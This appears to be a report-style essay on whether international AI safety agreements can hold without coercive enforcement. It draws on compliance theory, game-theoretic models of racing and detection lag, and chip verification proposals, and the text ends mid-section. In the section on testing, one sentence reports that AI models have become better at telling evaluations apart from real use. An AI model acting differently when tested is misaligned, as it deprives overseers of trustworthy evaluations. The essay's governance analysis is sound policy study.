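# Can International AI Agreements Work Without Coercive Enforcement?

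## What counts as enforcement, and what can take its place

An international agreement is a set of promises between states, usually written down, about what each will or will not do. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), puts the number of agreements and amendments in force at close to 200,000, on subjects from investment to nuclear weapons. No world police force enforces them. The United Nations Charter provided for troops to be made available to the Security Council, but as Hathaway and Shapiro point out in *Outcasting* (2011), no member state had by then signed the agreement needed to supply them.

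Most agreements do not mention a penalty. Koremenos coded a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty register for *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012) and found formal punishment provisions in 77, about a third. They appear in 46% of the economic agreements and 44% of the human rights agreements, but in 17% of the security agreements and 9% of the environmental ones. Yet states seem to keep most of their promises. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time.

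Promises about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are at the unenforced end of this range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices law. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists weak compliance and the minor consequences of violations among the defects of international AI governance. How serious these defects are depends on what else might lead a party to keep its promises, and on how much keeping them is worth.

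### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcome that the agreement caused. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) illustrates the difference with the whaling treaties. For most of their history, these treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, so they had almost no effect on whaling. Compliance appeared nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures. If an AI company that already tests every model promises to do so, it will likewise comply without changing its conduct.

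A rule can also change behavior when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but it still slows them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonable" speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months. Judging a rule's effectiveness therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it, and such estimates can be wrong. After the Soviet collapse, several successor states met their pollution commitments because their economies had shrunk, so their compliance is not evidence that the treaties worked.

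Some scholars concluded from cases like these that researchers should stop studying compliance. Putnam (2019) calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. The objection seems right, at least for practical purposes. Researchers can assess compliance without guessing what would have happened without the rule, and a party deciding whether to comply first wants to know whether the others are complying.

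The depth of an agreement is how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) give this definition in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* and suggest estimating depth from the state of affairs at signature, or from the trend just before. They illustrate why depth matters with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same low number, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, if states sign only agreements they can easily keep, a high rate of compliance is little evidence of whether they would keep harder ones without penalties.

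A related distortion, the selection effect, arises when the parties that join an agreement are the ones that would have complied anyway. Both problems contribute to the dispute between the managerial and enforcement schools. The managerial school traces most breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity or slow change, and prefers help to punishment. The enforcement school expects deep agreements to hold only if violators lose something when they breach them.

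### Sorting the responses to a breach

Coercive enforcement means deliberately making a party worse off because it broke a commitment. Non-coercive measures expose a breach, clear up a misunderstanding or help the party comply, and any harm to the violator is a by-product. Several common responses fit neither description well.

In the table below, the examples of fines, trade retaliation, force and lost votes come from Hathaway and Shapiro. The nuclear example is from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the trade review from *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, and the assistance clause from Koremenos's sample. The other rows are generic illustrations.

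| Response | Illustration | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | US states collect penalties from polluters under the Clean Air Act (a domestic case) | Coercive |
| Trade sanction | A World Trade Organization (WTO) member that wins a dispute raises barriers against the loser | Coercive |
| Supply cut-off | A violator of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty loses access to civilian nuclear technology | Coercive |
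| Force | The Security Council authorises states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait | Coercive |
| Reporting | Each party sends in data on its own conduct | Non-coercive |
| Peer review | WTO members examine one another's trade policies | Non-coercive |
| Funding and technical help | The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases provides for assistance to parties | Non-coercive |
| Publicity | A secretariat publishes the names of parties that missed a deadline | Non-coercive |
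| Reciprocity | One state cheats on a tariff deal and its partner raises tariffs in turn | Border case |
| Loss of membership benefits | The World Health Organization suspends the vote of a member that has not paid its dues | Border case |
| Public lists that move markets | A body names countries with lax rules, and banks avoid them | Border case |

Reciprocity means that one party stops keeping an agreement because another has broken it. Downs and colleagues treat this as punishment. In their model of a tariff treaty, the threat of a period of higher tariffs deters cheating, and the deeper the tariff cut, the longer that period has to be. But a state that stops complying after its partner has stopped is also simply leaving an agreement that has already failed.

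Some AI proposals share this ambiguity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states build verification features into AI chips to show one another that they are following agreed norms. The chips would not force anyone to comply, but the parties would understand that a breach invites retaliation, probably including an end to everyone else's compliance. The agreement formally relies on verification alone, but much of the deterrence comes from reciprocity.

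Hathaway and Shapiro call the loss of membership benefits "outcasting", meaning that the disobedient are denied the advantages of cooperation. They regard it as full law enforcement, and in a 2011 summary for the blog Opinio Juris they distinguish it sharply from mere shaming. They would also count WTO retaliation as outcasting. This report groups it with trade sanctions because the injured state raises barriers against a particular violator in response to a particular breach. Gustafsson (2018), in *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law*, treats the same benefits as reasons to comply. Members want what the agreement was made to deliver, and they also gain reputation, coordination, a say in decisions and global standing. A member that values these benefits has something to lose, whether or not anyone threatens to take them away.

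Public lists are even harder to classify. The body that draws up the list imposes no penalty, and each bank that reacts is only protecting itself. But if the body publishes the list expecting banks to react, the list works much like a sanction.

If only formal penalties count as enforcement, two-thirds of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have none, but by Hathaway and Shapiro's definition enforcement pervades international law. Whether agreements work without coercion can therefore depend on the definition used, even when the facts are the same. For that reason, borderline cases are labelled in the later sections. For example, Koremenos codes a right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment provision, so the Biological Weapons Convention counts as having one. A stricter rule would presumably lower her figure for security agreements below 17%.

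Violating a treaty may still have consequences even if the treaty has no penalty clause. Koremenos gives three possible reasons for leaving one out: the parties didn't need punishment, another clause served the same purpose, or everyone understood that violations would be punished but preferred not to put it in writing. She places the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the last group. Its text contains no punishment provisions, yet violators risk diplomatic isolation and Security Council sanctions as well as the supply cut-off in the table.

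### One promise and three levers

Suppose a party commits to reporting every training run above a set size and testing the resulting model before release. People have this kind of promise in mind for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A training run is the long computation that produces such a model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

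The size of a run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects thresholds that have been adopted or proposed. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Proposals for international agreements mostly start lower, between 10^21 and 10^25. More compute tends to mean more capability, and potentially more risk, so the threshold works as a first filter. It also determines much of the promise's depth, because a threshold above anything developers plan to train would not constrain them, repeating the problem with the whaling quotas.

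Promises by firms and promises by states also differ in how they are enforced. A firm makes promises about its own conduct, often in a safety framework, which is a published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A state mostly makes promises about the conduct of developers on its territory, and it may have to pass a law and fine developers who break it. An agreement with no coercion between states can therefore still rely on coercion within each state. A firm's voluntary promise is not backed by coercion unless a government provides it.

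**Transparency** covers the reporting, inspection, monitoring and publication that show whether a party is keeping a commitment. The simplest form is the developer's own report. Verification goes further by checking compliance without relying on the party's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some actors may see a strategic advantage in cheating, so goodwill is a poor foundation. Verification can also give honest parties some of the trust they need to limit their own AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that states may refuse to do so if they cannot trust rivals to do the same.

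For the imagined promise, outsiders could learn more about the hardware than about the run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Satellite images and power consumption can help find large sites, but none of these methods reveals what the chips are computing. The proposals they survey would check this with on-site inspectors, monitoring devices on or beside the chips, and re-runs of a sample of the declared work. If the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery, is longer than the time from training to release, the other parties learn of an untested model only once it is in use.

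The testing half of the promise is harder to judge. Publication can show that a developer ran a test and what the model scored, but not that the model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations do not amount to certification, and small changes in the wording of a test can shift the results considerably. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at telling a test from real use. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes more generally that companies' implementation of their safety frameworks can be mixed and is difficult for outsiders to verify.

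**Capacity building** is money, training or technology that lets a willing party comply. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes long-term help with training specialists, writing regulations and aligning standards, on the grounds that short-term support does not last in the least-developed regions. Under the imagined promise, a government could receive staff who understand a developer's report, along with a common method for counting compute and access to a laboratory that can repeat the tests.

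Aid from rich parties to poor ones is only partly relevant here, because anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford the paperwork. But even the richest developer lacks a reliable test. Scholefield and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so the most useful help with testing may be shared research. States have seldom written assistance into their agreements; Koremenos found it in 6 of the 234 agreements she studied.

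**Reputation** is what others infer from a party's past conduct about whether it will keep future promises. Downs and Jones describe it as essential to the leading theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. A state that hid a large training run might find others slower to share information with it or to believe its next declaration. A firm that did the same could lose customers, staff or the patience of regulators. No tribunal has to impose these consequences, but others must learn of the breach and care about it, so reputation can do little where transparency fails. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes continuously assessing each country's compliance and deliberately tying violations to its international reputation. Taken far enough, this becomes the market-moving list in the table, which is a borderline case.

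Even legally non-binding promises can influence conduct. In *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, Maas and Villalobos (2023) observe that informal norms are less enforceable than hard law but can still carry force and win adoption. They distinguish seven institutional models, one of which is designed to enforce standards or restrictions. Others are designed to build scientific consensus, coordinate policy or distribute the benefits of AI.

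A coercive version of the reporting promise would penalize breaking it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking the licences that allow chips to run, making chips deactivate themselves once they exceed a compute cap, and restricting trade with violators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on enforcement, beginning with diplomacy and economic sanctions. But its plan for reaching that agreement starts with confidence building and transparency, because the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

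## What theories of compliance predict

Theories of compliance disagree mainly about why a party would break an agreement. Some agreements address coordination problems, in which the parties may disagree over which rule to adopt, but nobody gains by breaking it once it is adopted. A country that abandoned the standard radio frequencies for air traffic, for example, would gain nothing and would endanger its own aircraft. Other agreements address cooperation problems, in which each party gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. If two countries cut their tariffs, both may be better off, but each government would still like to protect its own industries while selling freely in the other's market.

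AI agreements can involve both coordination and cooperation problems. Agreeing on a common method for counting training compute is mostly a coordination problem, while capping training compute is a cooperation problem. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends identifying the type of problem an AI risk poses before designing an institution for it. It favors narrow agreements on separate problems and gives AI in armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, as a suitable example. But even a narrow agreement can involve both types of problem, because states with little reason to resist a standard reporting form may still have good reason to enter false information on it.

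### The managerial explanation of breach

The best-known statement of the managerial view is *On Compliance* (1993), by the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes. They openly assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Nobody has collected data to support Henkin's remark about almost all nations, and it is unclear how anyone could. It is hard to say, for example, whether Iraq should get credit for respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia in the years when it invaded Iran and Kuwait. The opposite claim, that states keep promises only when it suits them, is no easier to test. Chayes and Chayes choose their assumption because they find it more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

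"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives three reasons why it is plausible that states generally comply with treaties. Reconsidering every obligation takes a lot of work, so officials follow the rule by default, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to win the argument. States also need not sign treaties that conflict with their interests, and years of negotiation tend to fit the text to what the parties want. Finally, states feel bound by law, and the paper's evidence is that they draft treaties carefully, which would be strange if they felt free to ignore them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a state that expected others to punish a breach would draft just as carefully.

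If states generally mean to comply, something else must explain most breaches. Chayes and Chayes propose three causes:

- **Ambiguity.** The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. There was no official quota, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the United States had broken the rule.
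- **Lack of capacity.** Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the gases it controlled. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Rich states can fail too: Iraq's nuclear weapons program obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, despite both countries' export controls.
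- **Time.** Changing an industry or dismantling an arsenal takes years, so a party that looks non-compliant today may be on its way to complying.

None of these causes calls for punishment. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, which makes unilateral sanctions look illegitimate, and retaliating over a minor breach can set off a cycle that does more damage than the breach. Their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995) argues that treaties rarely grant the power to impose sanctions and that parties rarely use it when they have it.

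Instead of sanctions, Abram and Antonia Chayes recommend better ways to settle disputes, money and technical help, and transparency. They combine these in a process they call jawboning, in which other parties ask a state to explain suspicious conduct and then examine the explanation in public and in private. If the rule was unclear, they clarify it, and if the state lacked the means to comply, they offer help. A state that still does not comply has no excuse left. It must either conform or openly defy the agreement, and even powerful states find open defiance uncomfortable.

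Their main example is a Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's periphery, facing outward, and the Krasnoyarsk station was about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The Soviet government maintained that the station tracked objects in space. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the station. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute, but it had also linked progress on future arms agreements to resolving it. The Soviet Union therefore stood to lose something it wanted, so the episode doesn't show that persuasion alone worked.

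These explanations of breach are easier to test than the general assumption behind them. If they are right, breaches should be most common where rules are vague, governments are weak or deadlines are close, and assistance should reduce them. Cases of capable states breaking clear rules for their own benefit would count against the theory, and Downs and colleagues find several. Developed countries were often the main violators of international fishing rules, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, which vague wording does not explain.

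Chayes and Chayes also cite a survey of two centuries of US foreign relations, in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised serious doubt about whether to comply. They take this as evidence that deliberate violation is rare. But the number would also be low if the United States had mostly avoided inconvenient commitments, which is the enforcement school's point about shallow agreements.

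### Why depth makes cheating more tempting

The enforcement school's argument rests on a standard model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties choose whether to comply or cheat. A party gets T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, and P if both cheat, where T > R > P. A party that complies while the other cheats gets less than P. In a single round, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would prefer R.

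Repetition can change this. Suppose each party complies until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

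δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In a shallow agreement with R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. In a deeper agreement with T = 9, it rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A party with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore keep the shallow agreement and break the deep one.

Depth raises the threshold because it increases the immediate gain from cheating, T − R, which a party weighs against losing R − P in each later round. A deeper agreement requires everyone to give up more, so a party that secretly gives up nothing gets a larger advantage over those that comply. That party must care more about the future for the later losses to outweigh the gain.

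This example holds the benefit of mutual compliance (R) fixed, but in real agreements it can vary. If R rises from 3 to 5 along with the temptation, the threshold falls back to 0.5. The table shows the three cases. Its last column gives how many rounds both parties must return to cheating if the punishment is temporary and δ is 0.9.

| Agreement | T | R | P | Lowest δ for compliance | Rounds of punishment needed |
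|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Deeper, same benefit | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Deeper, larger benefit | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

Deeper agreements are harder to sustain only if the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, as it does in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. Without a treaty, both sides charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. That limit depends on the payoffs they assumed and on a discount factor of 0.95. The general pattern seems plausible for tariffs and arms, but the model cannot establish how common it is.

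This model relies only on reciprocity, the border case, with no fines or trade sanctions. Even the enforcement school's own model therefore allows agreements to hold without coercion, up to a certain depth. Coercion can make deeper agreements hold, but a fine works only if someone is able to collect it. In the deeper agreement with T = 9 and R = 3, a fine of 4 would reduce the payoff from cheating from 9 to 5 and lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

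The formula is also optimistic in some respects. It gives the conditions under which mutual compliance can last, but doesn't show that the parties will reach it. If each expects the other to cheat, mutual cheating can last too. The formula also assumes that the parties discover a breach by the next round and that no single success is large enough to end the competition, and both assumptions could fail for AI.

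Threats of permanent punishment are also hard to believe. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, imagine a group of oil producers that agree to abandon their production limits forever if anyone exceeds them. One does, and the others carry out the threat. Later, the violator points out that it has already lost more than it gained and that everyone would benefit from starting again, which gives the others good reason to agree. A state that foresees this will not take the original threat seriously. Downs and Jones find few if any real cases in which states ended a treaty over a violation and then refused to make a similar one.

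A deep agreement that held without any threat of punishment would be evidence against the enforcement school. Downs and colleagues acknowledge possible examples, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the START treaty, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40%. They reply that these cuts look deep only in comparison with the plans of a Soviet Union that no longer existed. They may be right in this case, but the depth of an agreement is always measured against a guess about what would have happened without it, so a defender of the theory could explain away almost any counterexample in the same way.

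### What the two schools agree on

Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as support. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Nobody could watch the captains, and ships discharged several times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which keep it from mixing with oil. Compliance was nearly perfect, although the tanks were expensive.

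Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain or turn away ships that lacked the right certificate, and that detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine. Both probably mattered. Detention would have done little to stop discharges that nobody saw, and without the threat of detention, owners might not have bought new tanks.

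The schools also concede a good deal to each other. Chayes and Chayes would keep coercion for egregious cases, and they report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions, after years of exhortation had failed. Downs and colleagues think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They also expect individual states to impose the most effective punishments, without perfect coordination among all the parties. Simmons finds a similar overlap in the wider literature, where some leading theorists of power politics accept that compliance is fairly widespread, and those who emphasize shared norms do not rule out coercion as a way of spreading them.

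Compliance theorists disagree more sharply about transparency. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the cheater's expected gain. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters almost entirely because of the reaction it provokes. Which side is right probably depends on the kind of cheating. A secret weapons program is worth less if rivals learn of it early and prepare, even if they never punish anyone. A fleet that overfishes, however, keeps its catch even after others find out.

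Dai, a political scientist, notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has dominated work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In that work, institutions mainly provide information about who is complying, so that reciprocity or reputation can sustain compliance. Reciprocity has a serious drawback when many parties share the benefits of an agreement. Under a pollution agreement, for example, a state that resumes polluting to punish one violator harms all the others. It therefore matters how much compliance reputation can sustain alone.

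### How far reputation reaches

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman made the most ambitious case for reputation in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states are selfish and do not value law for its own sake. In Thompson's summary, they may still comply because a violation could lead other states to stop cooperating in return (reciprocity) or punish them (retaliation), or could make it harder to attract partners later (reputation). Guzman expects reputation to work even in agreements with many members, where reciprocity works badly, because other states lose nothing by lowering their estimate of a violator's reliability.

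Reputation can be added to the formula as an extra loss, L, that a violator suffers in its other agreements in every later round. The threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − P + L). In the deeper agreement, with T = 9 and R = 3, a loss of 4 per round would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. But that loss is twice what the violator would lose in the agreement it broke, which is worth only 2 per round to each party (R − P).

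Downs and Jones doubt that damage to a state's reputation in one area usually spreads to others. They compare states to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a website. A neighbor who has known him for years will not trust him to teach programming, but will still let him look after the house. Likewise, the United States had a better reputation at NATO, where it paid its bills, than at the United Nations, where it was behind on its dues. European and American governments also fought a war together over Kosovo while they were quarreling about banana imports.

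On this view, a breach damages trust in another agreement only if the same pressures affect compliance with both, as a recession might affect several trade agreements, and the violator values the second agreement no more than the one it broke. When American troops turned back from a landing in Haiti, for example, that gave Germany no reason to doubt American protection. Downs and Jones expect reputation to work best in trade and security and worst in the environment and human rights. Reputation also protects large states more than small ones in agreements whose benefits a partner can withhold, since others have more to lose by offending large states.

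Guzman accepts that a breach does less damage to a state's reputation in less closely related areas, but thinks that some of the damage still reaches them. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that a breach in one area can even raise expectations of compliance in another. For example, a newly elected Green government might be more likely to break a trade agreement and less likely to break an environmental one.

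Brewster also asks whose reputation is at stake. States last indefinitely, but governments decide whether to comply, and a government with two years left in office may ignore costs that arrive in the third. In the formula, the country might have a discount factor of 0.9 while its leaders act as if it were 0.6. A bad reputation can also fade quickly after an election if other states blamed the old government's policies. If they blamed the country's constitution, the damage lasts longer, but each government has less reason to try to repair it because no single government can do much.

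Another problem with Guzman's hope for agreements with many members is that excluding a country that missed its climate target from the next climate agreement makes the climate problem worse. The other members may do better to offer it help or an easier target. A bad reputation has consequences only if others are prepared to act on it, so the violator would have to lose opportunities in other fields, where the evidence that reputation matters is weakest.

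Brewster's last objection is that the theory may fit any outcome. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of trade law, Guzman's account was compatible with either a large or a very small loss of reputation. Downs and Jones partly answer this objection, because their two conditions predict where trust should fall. The conditions also suggest how to distinguish lost trust from punishment. States that have lost trust cooperate less where they expect the violator's next breach to hurt them, while states that want to punish choose whatever will hurt the violator most, even in an unrelated field. If most reactions were punishment, agreements that seemed to depend on reputation would actually depend on coercion.

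### Rules that become domestic law

In all these arguments, a state is a single actor deciding whether to comply. The lawyer Harold Koh, in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), looked instead at the people and institutions within states. He described a three-stage process. Officials, courts, companies and campaign groups deal with one another across borders, and through those dealings they arrive at an interpretation of a rule. The rule then becomes part of domestic law, official routine and political habit, which Koh called internalization. A leader who wants to break an internalized rule may have to change a statute, defy a court or overrule officials who have built their work around it.

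Chayes and Chayes describe an episode that fits this account, in which the pressure to comply came from within the American government. The Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defenses in space and favored a broad reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed full testing. Congress insisted on the stricter traditional reading. The Defense Department then created a legal unit to check every proposed test against an intricate set of internal rules, and appears to have applied them conscientiously.

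But the rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. They also depended partly on design limits that outsiders could not observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests on those terms. So a domestic rule can restrain a government while giving its rivals little reason to believe that it does.

Koh's theory assumes that courts, legislatures or officials can resist the country's leaders. If governments with independent courts broke international rules written into domestic law as often as governments without them, that would be evidence against the theory. Even strong institutions offer limited protection, because Congress can set a treaty aside, as a US appeals court confirmed in 1972. Habits of compliance also take time to form, which may be a particular weakness where the technology changes faster than the law.

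### The trade-off between depth and membership

A country can also avoid an obligation by never joining the agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that many countries would join such an agreement only when full cooperation would benefit them little more than no cooperation.

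A simplified version shows why. Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 0.3 to every country. No country will act alone, since it would pay 10 for a benefit of 0.3. A group gains from acting together once it has 34 members, because each then receives 34 × 0.3 = 10.2. If one leaves, the other 33 stop because their benefits no longer cover their costs, so the departing country loses as well. But if the group had 35 members, any one of them could leave and save 10 while the others continued. The agreement therefore settles at 34 members.

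Now suppose each cut is worth 3 instead of 0.3. Cooperation among all 100 countries would bring each a net gain of 290, compared with 20 before. But four members are now enough to cover their own costs, so a fifth can leave and the others will still make their cuts. The stable agreement shrinks from 34 countries to four, and it achieves only 4% of the possible gains, down from 34%.

Downs and colleagues see a similar trade-off. They suggest that a treaty might achieve more by admitting only states that will rarely need to break it and then setting a high standard. They leave open whether states have to choose between a deep agreement and a broad one.

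Barrett's result depends especially on the assumption that members can neither pay outsiders to join nor punish them for staying out. A broad, deep agreement that survived without payments or penalties would count against it. The result also depends heavily on how many countries matter. If the second example had only four countries, all of them would join. The agreement would capture all the possible gains, but it would end as soon as any one of them left.

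## How the incentives in AI change the prediction

Frontier AI is closer to Barrett's example with four countries than to his example with a hundred. A few states and companies have most of the chips and skills, so an agreement among them could achieve a lot even if nobody else joined. But it could be hard to sustain because being first may bring large and lasting gains, progress is fast, breaches may stay hidden, and private firms do most of the work. Cheating might be less attractive, though, if an accident could also harm the party that cut corners.

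Most of these features change one of four values in the repeated game: the payoffs from cheating alone (T), mutual compliance (R) and mutual cheating (P), and the weight states give the next round (δ).

### Large gains that may arrive soon

The prospect of a lasting lead raises T. The most extreme lead would be a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough for its owner to take control of everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could provide this advantage. AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task, could automate most labor, including research, and economic superiority would then turn into military superiority. They doubt that the winner would dominate the losers. If they are right, T is large but limited, and a state that falls behind can still hope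 to catch up.

A race doesn't require a prize that large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, however small its rival's next step. If safety work slows progress, both states do less of that work than would be best for them jointly.

Fast progress lowers the effective discount factor, δ, because the race may end before a cheater suffers the losses meant to deter it. If a party's discount factor is 0.95 and each round has a 10% chance of ending the race for good, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

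*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose in each round between careful and accelerated development. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If it is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries care mostly about the returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation can then last, provided that those returns are higher when both countries are careful than when both accelerate. If AGI seems close, the benefit of developing it first matters more. Large gains from being first and fast progress therefore both make countries less likely to comply without enforcement.

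### Breaches that stay hidden

The basic condition for compliance assumed that the other party notices a breach by the next round. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them and P in every round after that. Its total payoff is T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ), while complying is still worth R/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With an effective discount factor of 0.855 and a detection lag of four rounds, the left side is 0.534. The shallow agreement from the previous section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) requires 0.5, so it just holds. The deep agreement (T = 9, with the same R and P) requires 0.75 and fails. Without the 10% chance of the race ending, the left side would be 0.815, and both agreements would hold.

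In this model, either faster detection or a sanction can sustain the deep agreement. If the other party discovers the breach after one round, the left side rises to 0.855, above the required 0.75. If a sanction instead cuts the cheater's payoff in every later round from 1 to −3, the requirement falls to 0.5, and the agreement holds even with a four-round lag. The table shows how much punishment can substitute for faster detection, and vice versa.

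| Rounds until discovery | δ^k | Shallow agreement (needs 0.5) | Deep agreement (needs 0.75) | Penalty per later round that would rescue the deep agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | Holds | Holds | None |
| 2 | 0.731 | Holds | Fails | About 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Holds | Fails | About 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.534 | Holds | Fails | About 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.457 | Fails | Fails | About 5.1 |

Neither remedy works if cheating ends the race before anyone can respond. In the example, permanent compliance is worth 3/0.145, or about 21. If a secret training run wins outright in the first round and the prize is worth more than 21, cheating is the better choice because nobody can then impose the penalty. A harsh penalty can still deter a cheater that might fail, but not one that is nearly certain to win. The remaining options are to make cheating physically difficult or the prize smaller. *International Security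 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore compares agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause. In its example, two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue their safety research. One is six months behind, and catching up in secret would take it 12 months because it has less to copy from the leader as the gap closes. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own program. Complying is worth 2.5, an unanswered breach 3.2 and an open race 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, since cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5. The only punishment is a return to racing, so this agreement relies on reciprocity.

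But the time available to respond shrinks. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. By month 24, a secret program could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Deterrence therefore requires more intensive monitoring as the pause continues, and after about month 19 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about month 32, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. With a two-month delay in restarting the leader's program, the agreement would end at about month 11.

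Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The general pattern seems more reliable. If a pause lets compute grow, it needs faster or cheaper detection the longer it lasts.

### Few parties, but closely matched

Having few parties should help, because each has fewer rivals to watch and fear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this in a model without any agreement. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. If it does avoid one, the losing teams receive less the more hostile the teams are to one another.

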